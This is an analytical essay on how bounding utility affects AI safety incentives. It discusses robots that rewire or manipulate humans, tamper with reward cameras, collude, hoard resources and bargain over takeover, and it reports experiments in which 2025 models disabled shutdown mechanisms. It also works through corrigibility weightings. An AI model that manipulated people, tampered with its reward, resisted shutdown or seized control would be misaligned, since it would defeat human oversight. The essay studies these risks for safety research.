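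A program can have high fitness without being useful to humans. Let μ(f) be the average utility to humans of programs with fitness f. Harris's Theorem 7.1 states that if μ is continuous from 0 to f*, and therefore bounded, the expected utility of the population approaches μ(f*). In the proof, programs with fitness near f* have an average utility within some small ε of μ(f*). If μ never exceeds M in absolute value, the average utility of the other programs differs from μ(f*) by at most 2M. The total error is therefore at most ε plus 2M times the other programs' share of the population, and that share goes to zero.

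The total variation argument also applies here, with the stragglers' share of the population as the misplaced probability. If M is 50 and stragglers make up 1% of the population, they change the average by at most 1.

Harris also gives an example in which the conclusion fails. If utility is log f, a program with zero fitness has a utility of minus infinity, so even a tiny chance of one such program makes the expected utility minus infinity. The same problem can occur with finite values. Suppose 1% of programs have a utility of −1,000, and later 0.01% have a utility of −100,000. The low-utility programs become a hundred times rarer, but they still lower the average by 10.

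The theorem would still hold under the weaker condition that the average of μ² over the population never exceeds some fixed s². The stragglers would then contribute at most s times the square root of their share, and this still goes to zero. If μ has only a lower bound, the expected utility can end up above μ(f*) but not below it, so the lower bound is what prevents catastrophe.

None of this makes μ(f*) itself high. Harris proves that if humans reward programs for both capability and success in deceiving them, and programs pass on the two traits independently, evolution pushes both traits to their highest reachable levels.

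The bound on fitness matters separately from the bound on utility. In one of Harris's examples, a single line of programs becomes fitter so quickly that each new member outweighs the whole earlier population. Suppose 10% of each member's successors are locked copies, 1% continue the line and 89% have zero fitness. Average fitness then grows without limit, while close to 89% of the population has zero fitness in every generation. Bounded utility would still limit the harm these programs do, but only to 89% of the utility range.

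## Incentives to change the human, seek resources and tamper with reward

A robot in an assistance game may be able to change what the human wants, or interfere with the signals from which it learns what she wants. It also has some use for extra resources, whatever her goal is. A bound on utility weakens the incentive to do any of this when that incentive depends on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, but has little effect when the payoff is modest and nearly certain.

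### Rewiring the human

Stuart Armstrong describes an incentive to change the human in *Pascal's mugging in reward learning*. The title refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky's thought experiment about a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to kill a vast number of people if refused. The threat is almost certainly empty, but someone who maximises expected utility and considers each extra death equally bad will pay if the number is large enough.

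In Armstrong's version, a robot can perform brain surgery that makes a human behave in any way the robot chooses. Without surgery, she behaves in the standard way, which would be rational if she were pursuing a reward function R(STA). After surgery, she behaves in the way that best serves another reward function, R(MAX). Of the reward functions the robot considers possible, it selects R(MAX) because that is the one it could score highest on after the surgery. Armstrong calls that score Ω.

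To infer what she wants from what she does, the robot needs an assumption about how her goals turn into actions, which Armstrong calls a planner. Different pairs of planner and reward function can predict exactly the same behaviour. Let R(MAX)′ be the reward function that equals R(STA) if there is no surgery and R(MAX) if there is. Three pairs fit her behaviour:

- She is always rational and her reward function is R(MAX)′, so what she does after the surgery is what she truly wants in that situation.
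- She is rational only without surgery and her reward function is R(STA), so the surgery overrides her preferences.
- The surgery overrides her preferences, but her reward function is R(MAX)′ and by coincidence the surgery makes her do what serves it best.

The second pair is the sensible one, but a robot that never rules anything out gives the other two a small total probability ε. Watching her cannot reduce ε, because all three pairs predict the same actions. The game fixes θ at the start, so the surgery does not change it. The robot is betting that her true reward function was R(MAX)′ all along.

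Let V₀ be the value the robot can achieve without surgery, which is the same under both reward functions. Let V_S be the value that R(STA) would still have after surgery. Operating has an expected value of (1 − ε)V_S + εΩ, so the robot operates if

ε(Ω − V_S) > V₀ − V_S.

When V_S is 0, this becomes εΩ > V₀, the condition in Armstrong's post, which the post describes as slightly simplified.

Armstrong gives no numbers, but suppose V₀ = 80, V_S = 0 and ε = 0.001. If Ω is a million, the surgery is worth 1,000 and the robot operates. If no reward function in Θ allows a return above 100, then Ω is at most 100, so the surgery is worth at most 0.1 and the robot does not operate.

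The same bound fails when the robot can do little for her without surgery. If V₀ is 0.05, surgery worth 0.1 is the better option. When V_S is 0, a bound M protects her only if ε is less than V₀/M, so a larger bound protects her less. If a designer sets M at a million to be cautious, the robot may operate on someone with V₀ = 80 whenever ε exceeds 0.00008.

A bound also does little to prevent small changes. Suppose Ω is 100 and the robot could alter her tastes slightly, leaving R(STA) with a value of 79.99 instead of 80. The left side of the inequality is 0.001 × 20.01, or about 0.02, which is larger than the right side, 0.01, so the robot alters her tastes.

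The human in Armstrong's setup acts only after the robot has decided about the surgery. If the robot asked her first, it would learn something from her refusal, but it could still assign some probability to her being mistaken on this question.

Manipulation is a separate problem that arises when the robot's objective is whatever the human turns out to want. If the robot can achieve a utility of 0.2 on her present goal and 0.95 on an easier one, it gains 0.75 by persuading her to adopt the easier one, even with utility bounded by 1. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* mentions an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password and has an incentive to reveal it to them, because it indirectly earns reward when the user enters the password correctly. The paper's remedy is an "uninfluenceable" learning process, in which learning the reward function is like Bayesian updating about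 a fact that the robot cannot change.

An assistance game has this property if the robot updates correctly, because θ is fixed. But the property does not stop Armstrong's robot, which assigns R(MAX)′ the same probability before and after the surgery. The robot gambles on a belief it has not manipulated, so limiting the gamble still requires a limit on Ω.

### Putting the hypotheses on one scale

Ω depends on which reward functions the designer allows and on how large their values are. The designer can't infer the right scale from the human's choices, so she has to choose one for each reward function. One way is to make every reward function run from 0 for the worst conceivable outcome to 1 for the best. Another, which Armstrong suggests tentatively, is to divide each reward function by its V*, the best expected value the robot could achieve if it pursued that function alone.

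The difference matters because some goals are much easier to satisfy than others. One example of R(MAX) from the discussion under the post is "the human doesn't eat". A modified human could satisfy this almost perfectly, whereas nobody can come close to the best conceivable outcome for ordinary human goals. Suppose the robot can achieve 2% of the conceivable best for R(STA) and 100% for R(MAX), and surgery would reduce the 2% to zero. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), V₀ is 0.02 and Ω is 1, so the robot performs the surgery if ε is above 2%.

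Dividing by V* makes the best achievable value 1 under either hypothesis. The expected value is then (1 − ε) × 1 + ε × 0.02 without surgery and ε with surgery. The robot performs the surgery only if ε is above 50.5%, so it would have to believe R(MAX)′ is more likely than not.

Dividing by V* has its own drawbacks. It needs a zero point, such as the value of leaving the robot switched off, and it magnifies hypotheses under which the robot can hardly help. If the robot could save the human's life under one θ and only straighten her pictures under another, the two benefits would count equally.

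Armstrong doubts that dividing by V* once, at the start, will always work. Suppose the achievable value of R(MAX) is about 1 at first, but there is a one in a million chance of an invention that would raise it to a billion. V* is then about 1,000. If the invention arrives, the scaled value of R(MAX) becomes a million. With ε = 0.001, the surgery is again worth 1,000, while leaving her alone is worth at most 1. A bound that covered every outcome from the start would prevent this.

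The robot could instead recalculate V* as circumstances change, but Armstrong warns that this would make it inconsistent over time. Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that Alice wants a good garden or a working piano. In the morning it could achieve 40 points on either, so it divides each score by 40. It also plans for the unlikely event that the piano cracks and can earn at most 10 points. In that case, a whole day in the garden would earn 40 points, while a day split between the two would earn 30 for the garden and 4 for the piano. With each score still divided by 40, the garden day averages 0.5 and the split day 0.425.

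If the piano cracks and the robot rescales, it divides piano points by 10. The garden day still averages 0.5, but the split day now averages (0.75 + 0.4)/2 = 0.575, so the robot splits the day. In the morning it could foresee this and would prefer to stop its later self from rescaling, so a procedure meant to remove one incentive to tamper would create another.

### Several humans

The problem of scale also arises when a robot serves several people and maximises the sum of their utilities. Suppose two flatmates would each gain 10 from a quiet evening and a third reports a gain of 1,000 from a party. The robot arranges the party. The third flatmate isn't necessarily lying, and may be using a smaller unit. Philosophers call a person whose gains outweigh everyone else's a utility monster.

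If the robot limits everyone to a scale from 0 to 1, the third flatmate can contribute at most 1. People can still exaggerate within that scale. Suppose Ann's utilities for three films are 1, 0.9 and 0, and Ben's are 0.5, 1 and 0. The second film wins with a total of 1.9, against 1.5 for the first. If Ann falsely reports 0 for the second film, its total falls to 1 and the first film wins. Ann gains 0.1 and Ben loses 0.5.

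Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, get a common scale by restricting what a goal can be. Each goal is a set of states that a person might want to reach, and reaching one of them earns a reward of 1. No state in the set can lead to another, so a person can earn this reward only once per goal. The value of a goal is the probability of achieving it, so it lies between 0 and 1. They note that this prevents utility monsters from dominating.

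Their robot measures people's power to achieve whatever they might want, without trying to find out which goal each person has. In one version, the robot takes a person's probability of achieving each possible goal, squares it and adds up the squares. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes scores 2, while someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different results, scores 4 × ¼ = 1.

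The robot then favours people with little power. In the simplest case, it tries to reduce the sum of the reciprocals of everyone's scores. Scores of 8 and 2 give a sum of 0.625, and two scores of 4 give 0.5, so the robot prefers the equal pair. Giving the person with a score of 8 unlimited power would reduce the sum by only 0.125, while doubling the other person's score would reduce it by 0.25. Someone with a score close to zero could still outweigh everybody else. Heitzig and Potham intend this, because they want the robot to protect a person's last bit of power. They keep the scores above zero by making the list of goals broad enough that every possible course of events fulfils at least one.

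If each person has a separate assistant, the assistants may also interfere with one another. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* points out that one assistant can gain by changing another's reward function, because that changes how the other behaves. A bound on utility limits this gain, but the assistant may lose almost nothing by manipulating.

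### Large gambles

Bounded utility has a clearer effect on gambles. Under the utility function u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/10), which rises quickly at first and never reaches 1, a sure gain of 20 has a utility of 0.86. A 10% chance of 1,000 has an expected utility of 0.10, and raising the prize to a billion would not noticeably change that. A robot with linear utility would take the gamble, because its expected gain is 100 rather than 20.

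In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and MacAskill propose training AIs to treat money and computing power this way. The proposal is a safeguard in case training fails and an AI ends up with goals of its own, which the robot in an assistance game does not have. Their main example is u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, gets nothing if it fails, and thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. A payment of about $394 would make it cooperate, because rebellion has an expected utility of at most 0.5. At a 10% yearly discount rate, that comes to roughly 10 cents a day. An AI with linear utility and the same trust in humans would need an offer of nearly the whole universe.

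Diminishing returns alone would not achieve this. Suppose the AI's utility were the logarithm of its wealth, which grows more and more slowly but has no upper limit, and the universe were worth 10³⁰ dollars. For the AI to prefer a 51% chance of payment to a 50% chance of the universe, humans would have to offer about 2.6 × 10²⁹ dollars, roughly a quarter of the universe's value. Even under the bounded function, a payment can secure cooperation only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. Thornley and MacAskill accept that an AI almost certain of success would rebel.

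The curve can also flatten too early. Suppose the AI could steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of cooperating for a 51% chance of $394. With the function above, stealing has an expected utility of 0.09 and cooperating 0.50. With u(w) = 1 − e^(−w/10), stealing has an expected utility of 0.63 and cooperating 0.51, so the AI steals.

These functions have no lower bound. If u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/10), a loss of 100 has a utility of about −22,000, while no gain can have a utility above 1. The robot would therefore refuse any gain, however large, that came with a 1 in 20,000 risk of that loss. Thornley and MacAskill warn against combining such a function with the goal of maximising human welfare. Such an AI might disobey useful instructions because they slightly raise the risk of a terrible future, or even try to drive humanity to extinction to prevent something worse.

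This warning matters for assistance games because the robot's goal is the human's utility. A designer who applies this curve to the human's welfare would have to add a lower bound. Cutting utility off at −1 would stop small risks from dominating the robot's decisions, but the robot would then treat a loss of 7 and a loss of 700 as equally bad.

Evidence on whether training can produce risk aversion is recent. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained the small language model Qwen3-8B to avoid risk at low stakes, then tested it at astronomically high stakes. Forethought's paper describes the generalisation as substantial but imperfect. The choices were hypothetical, and an AI with a real opportunity to seize power might behave differently. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trained models on twelve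 versions of a written description of a risk-averse character. The training also increased the models' preference for short-term reward, and the paper advises against relying on risk aversion as a safety layer until researchers understand such side effects.

### Close to the ceiling

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that even a machine with modest goals still has something to gain when it has almost reached its maximum utility. Suppose a robot gets utility 1 if it makes 1,000 paperclips and 0 otherwise, and it is 99% sure that it has made them. It could count them again, buy better sensors or guard the warehouse. Raising its confidence to 99.9% adds 0.009 to its expected utility. If nothing else matters to the robot, that gain is enough reason to acquire the resources for these checks and safeguards.

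The bound limits the risks the robot will take. A robot with an expected utility of 0.99 can gain at most 0.01, so it would not accept a 2% chance of ending up with 0 to make the paperclips certain. But a sufficiently powerful robot may be able to acquire resources at almost no risk. In an assistance game, the human's other wants also count. If she needs the electricity for something worth more than 0.009 to her, a robot that knows this won't take it. The danger is that the robot's hypotheses about θ omit what she would lose.

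A curve such as 1 − e^(−x/10) also leaves the order of outcomes unchanged, so a badly written objective that ranks a catastrophe above everything else still does so after the designer flattens it. The curve discourages gambles, but a robot that can cause the catastrophe with certainty doesn't have to gamble. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) establishes conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI causes catastrophe by pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes, although simple or random behaviour would be safe. Under these conditions the remedy is to limit the AI's capabilities, and limiting them by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

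The bound also has to cover the whole utility function. The If Anyone Builds It web page *Can the AI be satisfied*, on whether an AI might get enough of what it wants and leave people alone, argues that a satiable preference plus an insatiable one is insatiable. For example, adding 0.001x to the function 1 − e^(−x/10) makes it unbounded. A sure 20 is now worth about 0.88, which still beats a 10% chance of 1,000, worth 0.2, but loses to a 10% chance of 10,000, worth 1.1. The unbounded part can go unnoticed in tests with ordinary stakes because it is so small there, yet it decides the choice when the stakes are large.

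### Taking the maximum by tampering

A robot may be able to get the highest possible reward without doing the task. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, in which the reward function gives a high reward to bad behaviour, from reward tampering, in which the agent bypasses or changes the process that calculates the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that replaces its reward function with one that always returns the maximum, which is the upper limit if reward is bounded.

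*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) discusses a cap on reward as a partial defence. A cap can prevent strategies with a low probability of an extreme payoff, but it cannot stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes so that it sees no dirt. The paper adds that designers may need to cap the total reward instead of the reward for each step.

Suppose the robot gets up to 1 for each step in which it sees a clean room, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. It gets 0.9 a step by cleaning honestly, for a discounted total of 90, and 1 a step by closing its eyes, for a total of 100. A cap of 1 per step doesn't change this. If the designer caps the total at 50, both strategies reach the cap, so the robot gains nothing by closing its eyes. But it also has no reason to clean after about 81 steps, when its honest total reaches 50. And if honest cleaning reaches the cap with probability 0.99, the robot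 still does better by tampering in a way that reaches it with probability 0.999.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also suggests giving the robot negative reward when it plans to replace its reward function. A limit on reward can weaken this defence. If no reward can be below −1, a robot that gets one penalty of −1 and then 1 at every later step has a return of 98, more than the 90 for honest work. The penalty has to be large compared with the return, not just with the reward for one step.

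The argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) does not depend on large rewards either. Cohen explains it on the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, with an imaginary box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an AI as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the AI has seen so far, since its reward could be the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera. The AI can test them by holding a different number, written on paper, in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so the AI concludes that its reward is the number that reaches the camera.

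From then on, the best plan for Cohen's AI is to control the camera and prevent anyone from ever interfering. Holding a 1 up to the camera is not enough, because people would notice and switch the AI off. The AI would keep acquiring resources even if this only raised its chance of maximum reward over the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷.

The argument relies on six assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
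- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
- It does not start with an overwhelming bias against the camera hypothesis.
- Experiments are cheap compared with what it could gain.
- Its possible actions are rich enough to include some way of taking control.
- It can beat less capable opponents in a contest that it is possible to win.

Whether the fourth assumption holds depends partly on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 10%, earns 0.9 a step honestly and could earn 1 by tampering. Suppose also that testing the hypothesis reduces its reward by 5 units. Over a million steps, the average gain from the test is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, so the agent runs it. Over 100 steps, the average gain is only 1, so the agent doesn't. Every reward is between 0 and 1 in both cases, so a short horizon protects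 against tampering in a way that a limit on each reward does not. Cohen recommends short-sighted agents as one possible solution.

Bounded reward may make it easier for AIs to collude. Cohen considers using one AI to guard against another and objects that the stronger AI could offer to secure maximum reward for both. With reward capped at 1, each can receive the maximum without reducing the other's reward. They would have more reason to compete for resources if gaining them increased their rewards without limit.

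Alex Turner and others reply that reward is not necessarily what a trained agent wants. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earned reward, and an agent that learned to win at chess may simply want to win. Cohen agrees about chess, where the hypothesis that reward comes from a tamperable computer is much more complicated than the hypothesis that it comes from winning. But he argues that an agent that has to master one unfamiliar video game after another must treat the score as evidence about what to do, which gives it a reason to test where the score comes from. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen gives a deliberately optimistic 10% chance that the assumptions would fail for every dangerously capable agent that incautious developers run. Bounding the reward does not settle this disagreement about what training produces.

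### Tampering in an assistance game

Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to any agent whose observations inform it about its goal. They argue that such an agent can never separate the message from what the message is about. The approaches they are concerned about include inverse reinforcement learning, from which assistance games developed. In an assistance game, the messages are the human's actions. For example, a robot that learns from an approval button might consider the hypothesis that the human values the button press itself.

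The assistance game has an advantage here, at least in the 2016 version, where the robot does not observe its reward. An AI that fools the camera sees its reward go up, which confirms the camera hypothesis. A robot that presses the approval button sees only a pressed button, which it would expect whether or not the human values the press, so its probability for the strange hypothesis that she does value it does not change. If that probability is 1%, utility runs from 0 to 1 and pressing the button does nothing for her ordinary goals, a life of pressing it has an expected utility of 0.01, far below honest help worth 0.9. As with Armstrong's surgery, the bound works here because the payoff depends on an unlikely hypothesis about what she wants. The robot might still help honestly and secure the button as well, if securing it lowers her utility only slightly under the ordinary hypotheses.

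A robot with the right goal may also interfere with what the human sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) finds that an assistant can have an incentive to do this when the human is noisily rational, meaning that she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Suppose option A is better than option B by either 2 or 6, with equal probability, and β = 1. If the human learns the actual gap, she picks A 88% of the time when it is 2 and 99.8% of the time when it is 6, and gains 3.87 on average compared with B. If the robot hides the gap, she acts on the average of 4, picks A 98% of the time and gains 3.93 on average. A tighter bound on her utility does not remove the incentive, because the incentive arises in decisions with ordinary stakes.

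### Giving an AI the maximum

If an AI wants a reward that its developers can easily provide, they could give it that reward. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends this for AIs that turn out to care about their own scores. Developers would give the AI a reward of 1 after each task unless they caught it undermining their control, and would add a small bonus for good work. The AI would then gain little from tampering, since it would already have nearly all the reward that tampering could provide.

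Suppose the developers promise the AI 99% of what it could get by taking control, and it gets nothing if it tries and fails. It then has no reason to try unless its chance of success is greater than 0.99 times the probability that the developers keep their promise. If it puts that probability at 0.9, the threshold is about 89%, and it may still try to take over if it thinks its chance of success is higher than that.

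The plan also requires developers to find out what the AI wants. The post describes offering Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, a choice of rewards after explaining the purpose of the experiment. In one of two trials the model reluctantly chose a charity donation, and in the other it declined to choose. It generally denied having preferences. An AI might deny them because it has none, does not believe the offer, or expects developers to disapprove.

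Satisfying the preferences that are easy to satisfy can also give the others more influence. If 90% of an AI's unintended motivation is a desire for high scores and 10% is a desire for power, satisfying the first leaves the second as the main reason for it to act against its developers. It could still lose its guaranteed reward if they caught it, so it would be more cautious than an AI that wanted only power.

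## Bounding the task reward so that safety objectives always win

The robots discussed so far obey only when they calculate that obeying is best for the human. A designer who doesn't trust that calculation can score obedience separately and give it so much weight that no amount of task success makes up for disobeying. With ordinary numbers, this works only if there is a limit on how much task success can count.

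### How large the weight has to be

Suppose a robot maximises a weighted sum of several scores, and the designer wants them to have lexicographic priority, so that no gain on a lower score can make up for any loss on a higher one. Each score above the lowest then has to satisfy

weight × smallest possible violation > total weighted range of all lower scores.

The right-hand side is the most a violation could gain, by moving every lower score from its worst value to its best.

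Suppose a robot's reward is a weighted sum of three scores. Obedience is 0, or −1 if the robot ignores a shutdown command. Honesty is 0 for a straight answer, −0.5 for a misleading one and −1 for a lie. The task score runs from 0 to 10 and has a weight of 1. A misleading answer loses half the honesty weight, which must exceed the 10 points the robot could gain on the task, so a weight of 21 is enough. Ignoring a shutdown command loses the full obedience weight, which must exceed the 21 + 10 = 31 points the robot could gain on honesty and the task together, so a weight of 32 is enough.

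If the task score could reach 1,000, the weights would have to be about 2,001 and 3,002. If the score had no upper limit, no weights would work. With a weight of 32 on obedience, for example, the robot would ignore a shutdown command whenever doing so raised the task score by more than 32. A task score with no lower limit causes the same problem, because obeying could then lower the score by any amount.

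The weights also grow quickly when small violations are possible. With five scores that each have a range of 1 and a smallest violation of 0.01, the top weight must be about 100 million times the bottom one.

Over many steps, a single violation can affect every later score. At γ = 0.9 the discounted ranges are ten times as large, so the weights in the example rise to 201 for honesty and 2,111 for obedience. At γ = 0.99 they rise to 2,001 and 201,101. If γ = 1 and the game never ends, no finite weights are enough.

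Even these weights don't stop the robot from lying today to avoid lying twice tomorrow, because the same weight applies to all three lies. If one lie today prevented a lie at every later step, the later lies would together count γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ) times as much as the one today. This ratio is less than 1 only if γ is below one-half.

### Five scores in order of priority

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses weights of this kind to make a robot corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. The robot adds up five scores, which the paper calls utility heads:

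- **Deference (U₁)** is +1 if the robot waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
- **Switch access (U₂)** is 0 if the robot leaves the chance that the off switch works unchanged, and falls as low as −1 the more the robot changes it.
- **Truthfulness (U₃)** is +1 if everything the robot says is true and −1 otherwise.
- **Low impact (U₄)** runs from 0 to −1 and measures how much the robot changes the prospects of a set of other goals, such as keeping the power supply on.
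- **Task reward (U₅)** is the ordinary usefulness of the result, between −B and B.

Their weights, α₁ to α₅, must be in descending order and leave these gaps, where c is the smallest impact above zero:

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

Each line is the condition from the three-score example, with both sides halved in the first two lines because deference and truthfulness each change by 2. If B = 1 and c = 0.5, the weights 20, 12, 11, 10 and 1 are large enough.

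Theorem 1 covers one round of a version of Garber and colleagues' partially observable off-switch game. Under the theorem, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch working, says only true things, has no impact on the other goals, and maximises the task reward within those limits. Overman and Bayati point out that, unlike the original off-switch theorem, Theorem 1 does not require the robot to be uncertain about the human's preferences.

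### Where the proof uses the bound

The proof shows that when a policy breaks one of the rules, correcting it raises the total score, even if everything else gets as bad as it can.

Suppose the robot sometimes acts without asking. Making it wait instead raises the deference score from −1 to +1, a gain of 2α₁. At worst, the change also turns true statements into false ones, raises the impact from 0 to 1 and lowers the task reward from B to −B. The total score still rises by at least

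Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅,

which is 6 with the weights above. Replacing a lie with the truth gains at least Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅, or 10. Removing an impact gains at least Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅, or 3.

The term 2Bα₅, the weighted range of the task reward, appears in all three margins. If B were infinite, none of these steps would work, whatever the weights. The step for switch access doesn't use B. For that step, Nayebi argues that a robot that waits never disables the switch, which assumes that the human never approves an action that damages the switch.

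Because the proof allows for the worst possible change in task reward, it covers a human who makes any number of mistakes. But the robot has to wait even when waiting is a bad idea. In the file-deletion game, it would always ask, although that is not the best plan. It would still ask if the loss from asking were much larger, up to the limit that B sets.

Corrigibility also does not guarantee a good result. In Nayebi's example, acting is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The robot waits, tells the truth and then takes the harmful action. Nayebi proves that the human's utility is at least 0 on average if she switches the robot off whenever she expects its action to be worse than shutdown, and if shutdown is worth at least 0 on average.

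The paper also proves that no single reward function can make a robot corrigible in every environment where the robot can replace all its later rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any genuine reward. A weighted sum of five scores is also a single reward. It is exempt from this result only if the robot cannot overwrite the scores, so that the task reward stays below B whatever the robot does to its sensors or code.

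### Errors in the learned scores

In practice, designers would have to learn at least some of the scores from data. Theorem 2 assumes that the learned total is never off by more than ε_model and that the robot's policy falls short of the best one by at most ε_ctrl. The probability that the robot breaks a rule in a single round is then at most

(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

With margins of 6, 10 and 3, the second factor is 0.6, so if both errors are 0.01, the robot breaks a rule at most 3% of the time.

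The paper's abstract describes the scores as learned to a certain mean squared error, but its theorems make the much stronger assumption that the error is limited in every possible history. A score that is off by 10 in one history in a million has a mean squared error of 0.0001, yet a robot that maximises the score may act to bring about that history.

Raising the weights widens the margins but also multiplies the errors. If the learned truthfulness score can be off by η, the total can be off by α₃η. Since α₃ is larger than α₄ and Δ₃ is smaller than cα₄, the theorem's limit on the failure rate is above 4η/c for any choice of weights. With η = 0.001 and c = 0.01, the limit is above 40%.

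### Many rounds

Theorem 3 extends the result to T rounds, in which the robot can also create copies of itself that inherit the five scores. A violation might now pay off later, so each of the three margins has to exceed

ε₀ = 2γB_max/(1 − γ), where B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅.

Nayebi calculates that in the most favourable case, c = 1, suitable weights exist when γ is below 1/3, and recommends clipping rewards when γ is higher. But the calculation raises one weight at a time, while B_max includes all of them. If the weights must also be in the right order, all three margins can exceed ε₀ only when γ is below 1/11. With γ that low, the robot values a reward two steps away at less than 1% of its full value. Clipping the task reward does not raise this limit, because the four safety weights alone make B_max too large.

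The requirement is so strict because the proof must hold even if one choice swings every score in every later round. A more far-sighted robot might still be corrigible, but the theorem does not prove it.

If the learned scores and the planning are perfect, the theorem rules out violations for any number of rounds. With errors, the limit on the probability of a violation contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1), which is about 8 billion at γ = 0.08 and T = 10. The limit is proportional to the error, as Nayebi emphasises, but it grows exponentially with the number of rounds. This is because a violation in the tenth round barely changes the discounted total, so a policy very close to optimal can still include one.

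The theorem's other two guarantees are weak as well. One concerns a "control meter" that runs from 0 to 1 and rises as humans lose control. Even if the robot breaks no rules, the guarantee allows a 96% chance that the meter passes 0.9 within ten rounds. The other guarantee, that the human benefits on balance, holds only if the lowest expected task reward in any safe history is at least B, the highest possible value. Even then, the permitted error is zero.

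### A gap that no number can give

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that giving shutdown commands a finite weight is not enough. They cite experiments in which 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a series of tasks. Most of the models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over the user's messages.

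In the model, the robot chooses both how to do its task and whether to shut down. The aim is for it to never block a shutdown the human has ordered, never cause one she has not ordered, and have task preferences that do not depend on its shutdown preferences. The last condition makes utility a sum of a shutdown part and a task part.

If the shutdown part ignored her command, the robot could not meet the other two conditions, because being on and being off would each have to be worth more than the other by at least the range of the task utility. The robot should therefore get a bonus for doing what she ordered, and the bonus must exceed that range. Benavoli and colleagues recommend building this bonus in. A robot that learned it from data that left out her commands would learn only whether people usually preferred it on or off.

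The bonus must grow with the number of tasks. If each task can change the total reward by 10, a bonus of 50 outweighs three tasks but not six. No finite bonus is enough for every number of tasks, and an infinite bonus makes the robot useless, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 2 and the robot can't tell a good result from a bad one.

Their solution is to keep two separate numbers, one for obedience and one for the task. The robot compares its options on obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. Ordinary number scales have the Archimedean property, which means that enough copies of any positive amount add up to more than any other amount. This lexicographic ranking is non-Archimedean, so no number of completed tasks can outweigh one act of obedience.

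The argument from many tasks depends on the total being unlimited. With a discount factor of 0.9 and one task per step, tasks that each make a difference of up to 10 can add up to at most 100, so a bonus of 101 is enough however many tasks there are. Bounding the utility of the whole history has the same effect without discounting. If every act of disobedience also loses at least some fixed amount, a large enough finite weight gives the same ranking of outcomes as keeping the two numbers separate, provided the outcomes involve no uncertainty.

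### Small and improbable violations

The two approaches differ when a violation is possible but not certain. If an action leads to a violation of size c with probability p, its expected loss is p × weight × c. In the example with three scores, obedience had a weight of 32 and the lower scores had a total range of 31. That robot would accept a 96% chance of ignoring a shutdown command in order to move the lower scores from worst to best. Reducing the acceptable risk to one in a million requires a weight of 31 million, and no finite weight reduces it to zero.

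No real-valued utility function can represent a lexicographic ranking that puts obedience above task performance, because such a ranking violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition. Under that condition, some gamble between a bad and a good outcome is exactly as good as a middling one. Here the bad outcome is disobeying, the middling one is obeying with a poor result, and the good one is obeying with an excellent result. The lexicographic ranking makes any gamble with a chance of disobeying worse than the middling outcome, so no such gamble can equal it.

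Nayebi's deference score avoids the difficulty because it depends only on whether the robot chooses to wait. Truthfulness, however, can depend on facts hidden from the robot. Suppose the robot is 99.9% sure that a program is safe to run. With the weights above, saying so has an expected loss of 2 × 11 × 0.001 = 0.022, so the robot says it whenever that raises the expected task reward by more than 0.022, even though the statement is false one time in a thousand. The proof replaces each false statement with a true one, but the robot can do that only if it knows which statements are false. A strictly lexicographic robot would say nothing about the program unless it was certain.

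The low-impact score can also have very small violations, because it is an average over the robot's beliefs. The proof assumes that the score takes finitely many values, so a smallest impact c exists, but c could be a millionth, and α₄ would then have to be more than two million times Bα₅. The 2026 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* suggests rounding every impact up to a multiple of some fixed step, so that the robot treats a trivial side effect as a full step. Alternatively, it suggests ignoring impacts below a threshold τ. An impact just above τ then has almost no penalty, so low impact no longer has strict priority, but the robot's impact will never exceed τ by more than 2Bα₅/α₄.

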